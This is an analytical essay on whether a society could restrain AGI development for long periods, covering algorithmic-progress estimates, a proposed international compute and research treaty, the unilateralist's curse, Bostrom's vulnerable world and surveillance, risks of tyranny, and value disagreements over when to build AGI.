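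These figures are too pessimistic in one respect, since a group that broke the restraint might align its AGI by luck. They also leave out asteroids, pandemics and other dangers that do not depend on AGI. But they show why a society that fears AGI should not simply wait as long as it can. At a constant hazard of 0.1 percent, waiting 1,000 years in this example would be worse than building AGI immediately.

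The conclusion depends on research making the step safer. If alignment cannot be solved, p never falls and the society gains nothing by crossing later. It would do better to look for a way to live without AGI and to reduce the hazard as far as it could.

### What makes the hazard rise

Better algorithms let people train an equally capable AI with less computing power. Researchers usually measure this by tracking how much computing power developers need each year to reach a fixed level of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also does the reverse, holding computing power fixed and tracking how capable the resulting models become.

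The estimate that Carlsmith used, that the computing power required halves about every eight months, has a wide margin of error. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) traces it to a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the computing power required would fall by a factor of 2.7 in a year, or between 1.8 and 6.4 across the confidence interval. An earlier study of image recognition found a halving every 9 months, with an interval from 4 to 25 months. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates for AI in general that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

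This uncertainty is enormous for a government trying to monitor computing. Suppose that training a dangerous AI takes 10,000 GPUs today, and that inspectors ignore any group with 16 or fewer. If a training run always takes the same time, a group with 16 GPUs could train that AI after 6.5 years at the central estimate by Ho and colleagues, after 11 years at the slow end of their interval, and after about 19 months if training efficiency improves sixtyfold a year.

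Small groups may gain less from new algorithms than these averages imply. The rate found by Ho and colleagues amounts to a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that the gain may have been only about 20-fold for small training runs of about 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations. Over the same period, hardware would improve 32-fold under Moore's law, the old rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

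This is only mildly reassuring, because a secret group would need far more than 10¹⁶ operations to build anything dangerous, and the measured gains are much bigger at larger scales. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as those tiny runs.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also attributes 72 percent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of computing, to a single change, the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text used to train it. If progress depends on a few large discoveries, a government has fewer ideas to suppress, but failing to suppress even one could undo years of work. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate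 that the transformer cut computing needs by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress would.

Hardware raises the hazard too, as chips become cheaper and spread to more places. Just Security reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, argues that chip export controls can buy time but that technology eventually gets past any such chokepoint. Barnett says most of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, are still in relatively few large data centres. He worries more about the number of chips elsewhere than about their share, because a few thousand untracked chips are as useful to a secret project when the world has ten million as when it has one million.

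AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to train one model across many distant clusters, and governments cannot recall a method once it is public. A secret project could use these methods to combine sites that are each too small to attract attention.

### Which losses a competent society could reverse

Barnett, who works at MIRI, asks how governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. He identifies 15 developments that could contribute, and judges five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible.

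The nearly irreversible developments all involve knowledge or software. Progress in algorithms is nearly impossible to undo, as is the discovery of a new, more efficient way of building AI. The same is true of catastrophically dangerous models once someone has trained them, released them, or let loose ones that can survive without human help. By contrast, governments could reverse their refusal to admit inspectors, their failure to punish violations, and the political influence of AI companies.

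Competence alone may not be enough to prevent AGI indefinitely. A well-run world government could remove most of the political obstacles, since it would have no rival states to reassure, and much of the trouble with hardware, since it could keep its chip industry small. But it could not make everyone forget an algorithm, and a stolen copy of a dangerous AI would still work.

Trained models are especially hard to control because they are much easier to run than to create. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need between 10,000 and 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a small portable drive. Developers also make many copies during training, and nobody has found a way to prove to outsiders that every copy has been deleted. A government that waits until a dangerous AI exists has to watch every cluster large enough to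 run it.

In a June 2026 paper, Barnett expects governments to need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. He argues that there will be no clear warning before it is too late. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or how capable an AI must be to start a dangerous chain of automated research. He therefore recommends acting early by tracking chips, keeping the chip industry concentrated and developing ways to monitor how people use the hardware.

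His paper lists plausible routes to failure, with judgements about how they affect each other. It does not estimate how likely any of them is, so it gives reasons to expect the hazard to rise but does not show how fast.

### A treaty that also stops research

The proposal by Scher, Barnett and colleagues is the most detailed plan for restricting both computing and research. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. Members would agree not to develop superintelligence or AGI that could automate AI research.

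The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Owners could keep running existing AI systems there, and researchers could still develop narrow ones, such as software for self-driving cars.

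Members would also forbid research that makes general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. The ban would extend to better AI chips and to training methods designed to avoid the limits. To detect cheating, officials could interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. If a country tried to build superintelligence, whether or not it had signed, members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

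The provision for surprise inspections looks weaker than the rest. Inspecting a suspected site would need unanimous approval from an executive council that includes the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The two countries would also gather their own intelligence on each other, which would help, but spies might not get inside a military laboratory.

The agreement would have no end date. A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The other countries could still use force against any later attempt to build superintelligence.

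Scher and colleagues intend the halt to be temporary. They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over many years and experts agree that their methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build the new AI cautiously. They think a five-year pause might not be enough and prepare for one lasting decades, partly because governments would also need time to deal with unemployment and concentrated power.

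They acknowledge that the agreement might not last that long. If leaders suspected a secret project, they might have to weigh the risk of leaving it alone against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### Would stopping research hold the hazard down?

Limits on computing cannot work for long without limits on research. Under an earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), governments would keep lowering their thresholds as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues calculate that if efficiency improves threefold a year, the largest cluster that inspectors can safely ignore must shrink by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. Governments would soon have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally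 undesirable and perhaps impossible.

Even imperfect restrictions on research would buy far more time. If they held efficiency gains to 10 percent a year, the number of chips needed would take 29 years to fall from 16 to one. At 1 percent a year, it would take about 280. Yudkowsky's demand for a complete halt is therefore stricter than a temporary delay requires, but about right for a society that wants to refrain indefinitely.

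Whether governments could slow research that much depends on how many people can do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might pursue an unfamiliar approach unnoticed. They also think some progress may continue despite the ban, so they propose that the coalition regularly test permitted models and tighten the limits if necessary.

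A halt to research could also lengthen the time that restraint has to last. A commenter on *New report*, a LessWrong discussion of the agreement, objected that the agreement would substantially slow practical safety research and so lacked a good exit plan. If researchers learn about alignment mainly by studying more capable AI, a ban on making it reduces the hazard but also slows the fall in step risk. In the earlier example, suppose a ban cuts the hazard from 1 percent a year to 0.1 percent, but research now takes 100 years instead of 25 to halve the step risk. The best chance of coming through is then about 72 percent, compared with 58 percent without the ban. If research took 300 years to halve the step risk, the best chance would be about 56 percent, slightly worse than without the ban.

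MIRI's researchers would reply that the AI that could teach people the most about alignment may be too dangerous to build. There may also be ways forward that do not depend on such AI. The same commenter liked the idea of pausing until people could become more intelligent or copy human minds into computers. Dath ilan seems to be trying something similar, more slowly, by paying clever parents and running an enormous secret project.

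In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith also warns that unused advances can build up during a long halt into an "overhang" that does harm when people finally use them. For example, if computers improved for 50 years while AI stood still, the first group to break the ban might leap far ahead of anything society had learned to handle. A ban on better chips would limit this, but would also hold back everything else that uses them.

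### Learning to hold for longer

Supporters of a longer halt can reasonably reply that a society able to hold back for decades would learn from experience. Its inspectors would find new ways to detect hidden projects, and each failed attempt would reveal a weakness they could repair. Methods for preventing AGI might improve faster than methods for building it, and the hazard would then fall. If it started at 1 percent a year and halved every 48 years, restraint would have an even chance of lasting forever.

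A long record of success would be encouraging, but it would not prove that anyone had learned to make restraint more reliable. Suppose the true hazard, the rate at which restraint fails, is equally likely to be 2 percent or 0.1 percent a year. The expected hazard is then 1.05 percent. If restraint survives for 50 years, the lower figure becomes more plausible and the expected hazard falls to 0.63 percent. After 100 years it falls to 0.35 percent, even though the true hazard has not changed.

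Learning also has a limit. If the hazard never falls below some minimum, perhaps because a few people will always be willing to try building AGI, restraint cannot last forever. To remove that minimum, a government might need ever more surveillance as science advanced, or it might have to stop science generally. Some critics consider either outcome a disaster comparable to the one it was meant to prevent. Others think that only a narrow part of science would need to slow down, and that people could flourish while the rest continued without ever leading to AGI.

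For the first few decades, a society planning to build AGI eventually and one planning never to build it could use much the same inspections and limits on computing. They would differ most over alignment research. The first society has to keep learning how minds can be built, and some of that knowledge would help anyone trying to build AGI in secret. The second can forbid the research, but if somebody breaks the ban on AGI after 300 years, the society will know no more about alignment than it did at the start.

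## The case that a few people would still build it

A ban on AGI, whether for a century or forever, has to stop everyone who could build it. According to the argument from temptation, some people would try even in a society as sane as dath ilan, and they would not need to be stupid, selfish or mad to do so.

### Motives that survive in a sane society

One motive is curiosity. The scientist Michael Nielsen did much of his work from 2011 to 2015 on AI, and later came to fear that it might end in catastrophe. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) says that curiosity and the drive to create are part of his identity, and calls their conflict with this fear "sometimes gut-wrenching". He considered changing careers and taking his book about neural networks offline. He did not respond by building something dangerous, but his account suggests that people can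 understand a technology's danger and still badly want to see how it works.

Another motive is glory. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a government that bans nuclear physics and cannot explain why. Students shut out of their field would guess at the reason, and some who guessed correctly would tell their colleagues to impress them. A wiser society might admire such people less, but whoever built the first safe AGI could still expect the gratitude of everyone who lived afterwards. A scientist may also go ahead against the advice of most of his field, as He Jiankui did in creating the first gene-edited babies, which he announced in 2018.

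Grief is probably a weaker motive for building AGI in dath ilan than on Earth, because almost everyone who dies there is cryonically preserved and prediction markets forecast that they will be revived. It would mostly motivate people who distrusted that forecast or could not bear to wait. Bostrom points out that anyone who cares a great deal about people now alive has reason to count delay as a loss, since some of those people will die of old age in the meantime.

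The hardest motive to remove is a sincere belief that acting would help everyone. In 1939, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction. He vowed to tell nobody, because he thought the discovery threatened mankind. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat was conscientious throughout, but a change in circumstances led him to act.

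Others act because they object to the secrecy. In the late 1970s, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy let a small elite set policy without public scrutiny. A principled dath ilani who learned what the Keepers had hidden might feel the same way.

### The most optimistic person decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a group can make a harmful choice even if no one in it is vain or greedy. They assume that everyone wants what is best for everyone, but that each person has to estimate how much good an action would do. If any one of them can act alone, the person with the highest estimate decides for the rest. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas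 Austin, a wealthy grazier, released some because he thought a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose the true value of building AGI is −1, so nobody should do it. Each person's estimate is the true value plus an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Anyone whose estimate is positive builds. One person therefore builds with probability

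p = 1 − Φ(1/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and at least one of N people builds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Standard deviation of each person's error | 1 person | 5 people | 20 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 58% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 11% | 37% | almost 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 3% |

If a typical error is as large as the true value, one person will probably hold back, but twenty people almost certainly won't all do so. Halving the errors cuts the risk that at least one of the twenty builds AGI from 97 percent to 37 percent, while halving the number of people cuts it only to 82 percent. But if 150 people can build AGI, the risk is back at 97 percent even with the smaller errors.

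In the bottom row, errors a quarter of the original size keep the risk at 3 percent even with 1,000 people. That result assumes errors follow a normal distribution, in which only about one person in 32,000 makes an error four standard deviations too high. Such large errors are probably more common in reality, because a clever person can fall ill, lose a child, or follow a persuasive argument with a hidden flaw. If one person in 10,000 goes badly wrong in such a way, however well everyone else reasons, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people builds AGI is about 10 percent. For 10,000 people, it is 63 percent.

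Secrecy limits how many people among dath ilan's public could build AGI, but the secret project produces a great many researchers who know how minds might be built. One of them could become wrongly convinced that the work is finished.

### Shared mistakes and shared work

The dath ilani resemble one another and attended much the same lessons, so their errors would be correlated. If half of the variance in their errors is common to everyone, the chance that someone wrongly builds AGI falls from 58 percent to 41 percent for five people, and from 97 percent to 65 percent for twenty. If they all made exactly the same error, the chance would be 16 percent for a group of any size.

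People who think alike therefore produce fewer lone optimists, but they are also worse at catching a mistake they share. When errors are independent, a majority of five people wrongly favours building 3 percent of the time. That rises to 11 percent when half the variance in their errors is shared, and when the errors are identical, a vote is no better than one person's opinion.

The need for collaborators is a stronger protection. One person can publish a secret, but training a frontier AI has so far taken a large organisation. Suppose a project needs five willing people out of twenty. With the larger errors, the chance of finding them is 20 percent, compared with 97 percent if one person is enough. If the project needs ten, the chance is about 0.04 percent. Competence helps far more when several people must all make the same mistake. With errors half as large, the chance of finding even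 five willing people is less than 0.01 percent.

This protection weakens as better algorithms let smaller teams do the work, and it is also weaker in a large population. Among 1,000 people, about 160 would favour building with the larger errors and about 23 with the smaller ones. Either group is large enough to form a team of five, if its members can find each other without attracting attention. Some recruits will probably be convinced by the same mistaken argument as the founder, and the founder might not tell the others what they are building.

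The same arithmetic can work against restraint. Bostrom and colleagues note that when an initiative needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic person can spoil it. Suppose a treaty against AGI would be worth +1 to the world, but twenty governments must all ratify it and each judges it with the larger errors. Each government has a 16 percent chance of wrongly refusing, so there is only a 3 percent chance that all twenty ratify. Dath ilan avoids this problem by having one government.

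### Deferring to other people's judgement

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good should become more reluctant to do so, until the group as a whole is no longer biased towards acting.

They could begin by sharing what they know. That is difficult when the information is itself dangerous, and people often still disagree after hearing the same briefing. Nielsen suspects that physicists and economists judge catastrophic risks differently because of intuitions each group built over thousands of hours of training, which a briefing could not pass on.

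People can also correct their own optimism without talking to anyone. Sensible bidders at an auction know that the winner has probably overestimated the prize, so they bid less than they think it is worth. Similarly, someone tempted to build AGI should consider that, if nobody else is in favour, they have probably overestimated its value. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which an initiative is as likely to be good as bad, and people's errors in judging its value are typically as large as the differences between good and bad initiatives. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, rather than above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. If the true value is −1, this caution cuts the chance that at least one of the four acts from about 50 percent to 9 percent.

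A dath ilani who came up with the idea of AGI alone could reason that other clever people must have had it too, and that since nobody seems to have built one, they presumably had a reason not to. Rotblat assumed in 1939 that other scientists were doing experiments like his, and he was right. This reasoning is the best answer to the argument from temptation, because the dath ilani learn decision theory as children. It works less well on someone who believes they have discovered an alignment method the others lacked, since they can explain why everyone else was right to hold back but they need not.

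Finally, people can keep their opinions and obey a common rule, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". One possible rule is a majority vote among everyone able to act, but this may favour enthusiasts, because people who thought the project was a bad idea may never have developed the ability to carry it out. A vote among everyone affected would avoid this bias, but dath ilan cannot hold one while its public does not know about AGI. Its people defer to the Keepers instead. This stops anyone else from acting alone on a mistaken judgment, but it exposes the whole world to the Keepers' mistakes.

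*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, defends people who act alone. It builds on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that much progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons.

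History is a poor guide to a mistake that kills everyone, since no later success could make up for it. But the defence of mavericks still applies to whistleblowers. If the Keepers became corrupt, or were about to approve an unsafe AGI, dath ilan might depend on one person being willing to defy them. A society that trains everyone never to act alone loses that protection.

### Keltham

Keltham, the young dath ilani in *planecrash*, is the fiction's test of whether such an upbringing is enough. He has landed in a world where Hell is real. By *the meeting of their minds*, he has decided to end Hell with a plan that may destroy all of Creation and kill trillions of innocent people.

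He does not want to destroy Creation, and he has deliberately kept the pain he feels about it. Reducing that pain would make him readier to destroy Creation even when that would be a mistake. The goddess Pharasma, with whom he expects to deal, might also see reducing it as preparation for extortion. He is in effect threatening a whole world on his own judgement, though he makes sure that he really would choose to destroy it if Hell remained.

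Carissa Sevar, a wizard from that world, also wants to end Hell, but by her values losing everything else would be the worst possible outcome. She and Keltham have magically enhanced intelligence and cast spells to read each other's thoughts, so they can share information better than any committee could. She still finds that he does not care about what she gets out of existence and cares about things that do not matter to her. The unilateralist's curse arises when people who share a goal misjudge how to reach it. Better information can correct such mistakes, but Keltham and Carissa want different things.

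Keltham was something of a misfit at home, where the government did not want to pay him to have children. He is dangerous because, when he had to choose between looking after himself and doing something about Creation, he chose Creation. Carissa wishes he had been more selfish, because he might then have held out for a safer plan. The scene contrasts his values only with Carissa's, so it leaves open how many other dath ilani would do the same in his place.

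It is clearer about what he has lost. In dath ilan, a Keeper is supposed to help someone who has been through something shattering, and holding yourself together by willpower is only for emergencies. Keltham had no Keeper and held himself together alone. He then limited how far he would repair himself, in case the repaired version had different reasons for destroying the world. When he left dath ilan, he kept his training but lost the people who would have checked how he used it.

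This is a harsh test, since few people will ever have to decide what to do about Hell. It also doesn't show how often a real person would break a ban on AGI. But Yudkowsky and his co-author evidently believe that a dath ilani can be brilliant, well trained and sincerely horrified by what he plans to do, and still risk everyone's life without their consent.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

If education cannot stop everyone from building AGI, somebody has to stop the rest. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

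His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard realizes this is possible in 1933 and wants his colleagues to stop publishing. Few will listen unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the secret. Dath ilan's highest Keeper faced much the same dilemma, and escaped it only because the Representatives trusted her.

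Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives. Many are self-interested, and a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim it is true.

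An AGI that anyone could build might be worse than a bomb that anyone could build, because its builder could cause a disaster without intending to. Bostrom has a separate category for technologies with a hidden danger, which even well-coordinated people would use because they mistakenly believed the benefits were greater. An easily built AGI would be dangerous in the hands of both people who wanted to kill and people who expected it to do good, and the second group is probably much larger.

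He doubts that improving people's motives would help much. He guesses that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilization. If one is enough, the number willing has to fall to zero. If the threshold could equally well lie anywhere across three orders of magnitude, halving the number of willing people moves society about a tenth of the way along that range. Across six orders of magnitude, it moves society only a twentieth of the way.

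Bostrom therefore proposes effective global governance, which dath ilan already has, and extremely reliable preventive policing. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software monitors the recordings and alerts an officer if someone seems to be acting suspiciously, and the officer can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world GDP. It might need to be in place before the dangerous invention appears, since it would take years to build and there might be only days of warning.

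The policing would have to be very good. If 100 people try to build AGI over the whole period of restraint, the police need a 99.97 percent chance of stopping each one to have a 97 percent chance of stopping them all. While AGI requires a large data centre, the police can mostly watch data centres. If a few ordinary computers become enough to build it, the police have to distinguish forbidden programming from ordinary programming, which probably means seeing what people type.

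A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that mass surveillance is only one possible defence. Good vaccines or protective equipment could stop an engineered pandemic without surveillance. The nearest equivalent for AGI is probably an aligned AGI that can stop the others, which dath ilan's secret project is trying to build. If it succeeds, the government could relax its surveillance. A society that permanently renounced AGI would have to continue surveillance indefinitely or find another defence.

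### The danger of tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that people who turn to world government for protection could create something worse. In his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), he writes that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and that only a small fraction of the brutality was necessary to keep them in power.

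The main totalitarian regimes did not last long. In extracts posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan attributes much of this to the problem of succession. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China relaxed after Mao. A totalitarian state must let its future leaders learn from freer neighbours or fall behind, and what they learn can weaken their faith in the system. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, so Caplan considers movement towards world government the great political danger, and any technology that eases succession the great technological one.

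Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that such a government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand, a figure he repeated on Econlib (2008). He admits that this is a guess, but it is higher than the 3 percent chance that dath ilan's markets give to the preserved never living again, for any reason, although a tyranny might revive them. His figure was for Earth, which had no world government, so by his reasoning the risk in dath ilan should be higher.

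The legal scholar Ilya Somin adds, in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government*, that people harmed by a world government could not leave for another country. Caplan also argues that tyranny makes other disasters more likely, because subjects are afraid to report bad news. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan cautions that totalitarian methods still work well for goals that brute force can achieve. Raiding illegal laboratories is one such goal, but judging whether an AGI is safe depends on researchers who are willing to tell their superiors that it isn't. A frightened society might therefore enforce its ban perfectly and later lift it for an AGI that proves fatal.

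In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* (2008), the sociologist James Hughes replied to such fears that anarchy also has risks. Bostrom concedes that a surveillance system kept in reserve would be a step towards "turnkey totalitarianism". But he argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a panicked government from building a worse one after a disaster. Its designers could also require several independent bodies to approve each use, and show officials only the information they need. Even if some added risk of tyranny remained, he thinks it might be worth accepting, though he does not claim to have shown that it is.

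Herb Kahler, a reader of Caplan's 2005 post, also defended world government, arguing that dictators usually justify their powers by pointing to a foreign enemy, which a world government does not have. Dath ilan's government justifies its powers by the danger of AGI instead, and since the public does not know about that danger, no citizen can judge whether it still justifies them. Requiring several bodies to approve each use of those powers would help only if some of them knew the secret and did not answer to the Keepers.

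### Is surveillance part of competence?

Setting up dath ilan's surveillance took competence. The Representatives had to agree to it and trust later officials not to abuse it. Surveillance could easily be counted as another thing competent people do together, like running a fire service.

But civilizational competence depends on accurate shared beliefs, and surveillance is meant to catch people who do not share them, or who share them and build AGI anyway. A society can also have either one without the other. Totalitarian states watched their people closely and were often badly wrong about the world. A competent society might refuse to watch its citizens because it valued their privacy, or because it feared how a later government would use the cameras. Dath ilan's restraint therefore requires surveillance in addition to competence. If surveillance counted as part of competence, so could anything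 else that helped the restraint last, and competence would be sufficient by definition.

Competence can reduce how much surveillance a society needs. If a dath ilani education reduced the number of people who try to build AGI from 100 to one, the police would need a 97 percent chance of stopping that person, instead of a 99.97 percent chance of stopping each of the 100, to have the same 97 percent chance of stopping everyone. They might manage that without requiring anyone to wear a camera.

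## The case that reasonable people would disagree about waiting

A dath ilani education might stop most people from building AGI by mistake. It would do less to stop someone who agrees with the Keepers on every fact but thinks the wait is too long. Keltham and Carissa could read each other's minds and still wanted different things. People in a society could likewise understand each other and disagree about when to build AGI.

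### What shared information can settle

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people cannot "agree to disagree" if they have the same priors (the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence) and their current estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. When both conditions hold, their estimates must be equal, even if neither has shown the other any evidence.

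Suppose Ana and Ben both start by thinking that a certain AGI design has a 20 percent chance of being catastrophic. Ana runs tests whose results are three times as likely if the design is dangerous, and her estimate rises to 43 percent. Ben's independent tests give results that are twice as likely if it is safe, and his estimate falls to 11 percent. When they exchange estimates, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was, and both move to 27 percent.

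It is a strong assumption that people share the same priors. If Ben had started at 2 percent, the same evidence would have left him at 3 percent and Ana at 27, and neither would have made an error in reasoning. Priors matter most when evidence is scarce, and here it is scarce because nobody can build a hundred AGIs and count how many cause disasters. Dath ilan's shared schooling probably brings people's priors closer together, so this gap may be smaller there than on Earth.

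The theorem also covers only beliefs. Ana and Ben can agree on 27 percent and still disagree about whether to build AGI if only one of them has a dying child.

A moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts, could object that this is also a disagreement about beliefs. If "it is wrong to wait another century" is true or false, Aumann's result should apply to it. But Ana and Ben would need the same priors about morality, and it isn't clear what evidence would bring them together if their priors differed. Part of their disagreement would remain in any case, because a mother who wants her own son to live is not making an ethical mistake that a stranger could correct by telling her his probabilities.

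### Conscientious people in conflict

The philosopher John Rawls thought disagreement of this kind was normal. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he described the "burdens of judgement", the reasons why people who think carefully and want to be fair still reach different conclusions. The evidence may be complicated and point in different directions. People who agree on which considerations matter can weigh them differently, partly because their experiences in life differ. Many concepts are vague in borderline cases, and there are often serious moral considerations on both sides.

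"Safe enough to build" is a vague concept. A doctor who has watched patients die and an engineer who has investigated plane crashes might read the same safety report and draw the line in different places. Rawls expected free people to keep disagreeing about the deepest questions, and thought only an oppressive state could make a whole society agree on one answer. He was writing mainly about religion and moral philosophy, and he did think reasonable people could agree on basic rights. Even so, if he was right, it would be odd for a billion free people to agree on how long to wait for AGI. The people of dath ilan have never had to agree on this, because hardly any of them know the question exists.

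James Madison wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued against this in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* (1995). He imagined people who always do what they sincerely believe is right. Their knowledge would still be limited and their moral views would differ, so they would come into conflict and need some authority to settle it, by force if necessary.

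Such people may be harder to govern than selfish ones. Someone who wants to build AGI for the money will stop if the government pays him enough. Someone who believes that each year of delay condemns millions to die cannot accept the payment, because he would see it as selling their lives. An official who believes that building now would endanger everyone who will ever live cannot give way either.

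### Two answers from Nick Bostrom

Bostrom has supplied the best-known arguments for both sides of this disagreement. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* argues that if people could one day spread through the galaxies and live good lives in enormous numbers, every year of delay loses a great many of those lives. A utilitarian, who wants as much total happiness as possible, might conclude that everyone should hurry. Bostrom concluded that they should be careful, because extinction would lose the whole future, rather than the small part lost to delay.

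Suppose the future would last T years and every year of it would be equally good. A delay of d years loses a fraction d/T. If the risk of extinction is small to begin with, lowering it by Δ gains about Δ. The delay is therefore worthwhile if

d < Δ × T.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years, lowering the risk by one percentage point justifies waiting 10 million years, which is roughly the figure Bostrom gave.

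The answer is very different for someone who cares only about people who already exist, since they would all be dead long before then. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes up this "person-affecting" view. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and people now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Building it immediately, at a risk x of killing everyone, therefore raises life expectancy if

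(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33 percent.

Bostrom may not have changed his mind. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his 2014 book, already lists the point that caring about present people favours speed. In a note on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he also meant to cover the impersonal view but left it for future work that "might never get done".

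Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew strong objections. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls its support for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and would like to reach 65 without being killed by an AI. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong copy complained that the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, and that people will quote it as a case for acceleration anyway. Bostrom apparently replied that he would not defend this as the correct view all things considered, but that it might be one caucus in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly where someone unsure about ethics lets different moral theories bargain. So one thoughtful person can be divided about how long to wait.

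### The same forecast, different dates

Bostrom goes on to ask how long people should wait if research gradually makes AGI safer. His models make it possible to keep the facts the same and change only what a person cares about. These are the waits that would be best for people now alive:

| What the person cares about | 50% risk, falling by 1% of itself a year | 80% risk, falling by 1% of itself a year | 50% risk, halving every year |
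|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life equally | Build now | 14 years | 3.9 years |
| Later years less, by 3% a year | 29 years | 76 years | 3.9 years |
| The same, but life after success is worth twice as much | Build now | 27 years | 3.2 years |
| The same again, but extra years matter less in a long life | 4.4 years | 32 years | 3.6 years |

When research is slow, people who agree completely about the risk can still disagree about whether to build AGI now or in 29 years, whereas their preferred dates differ by only about eight months when it is fast. Differences in values therefore cause the most disagreement when alignment is hard, and dath ilan's researchers have already been working on it for generations.

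People may disagree because their circumstances differ, as well as their values. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier date. He considers and rejects a "full cup" view, on which living much past 70 adds little to a life. That view would favour a later date, because the young would have the most to lose. He also notes that people's opinions may not follow their interests, since grandparents and grandchildren may each prefer the date that is better for the other.

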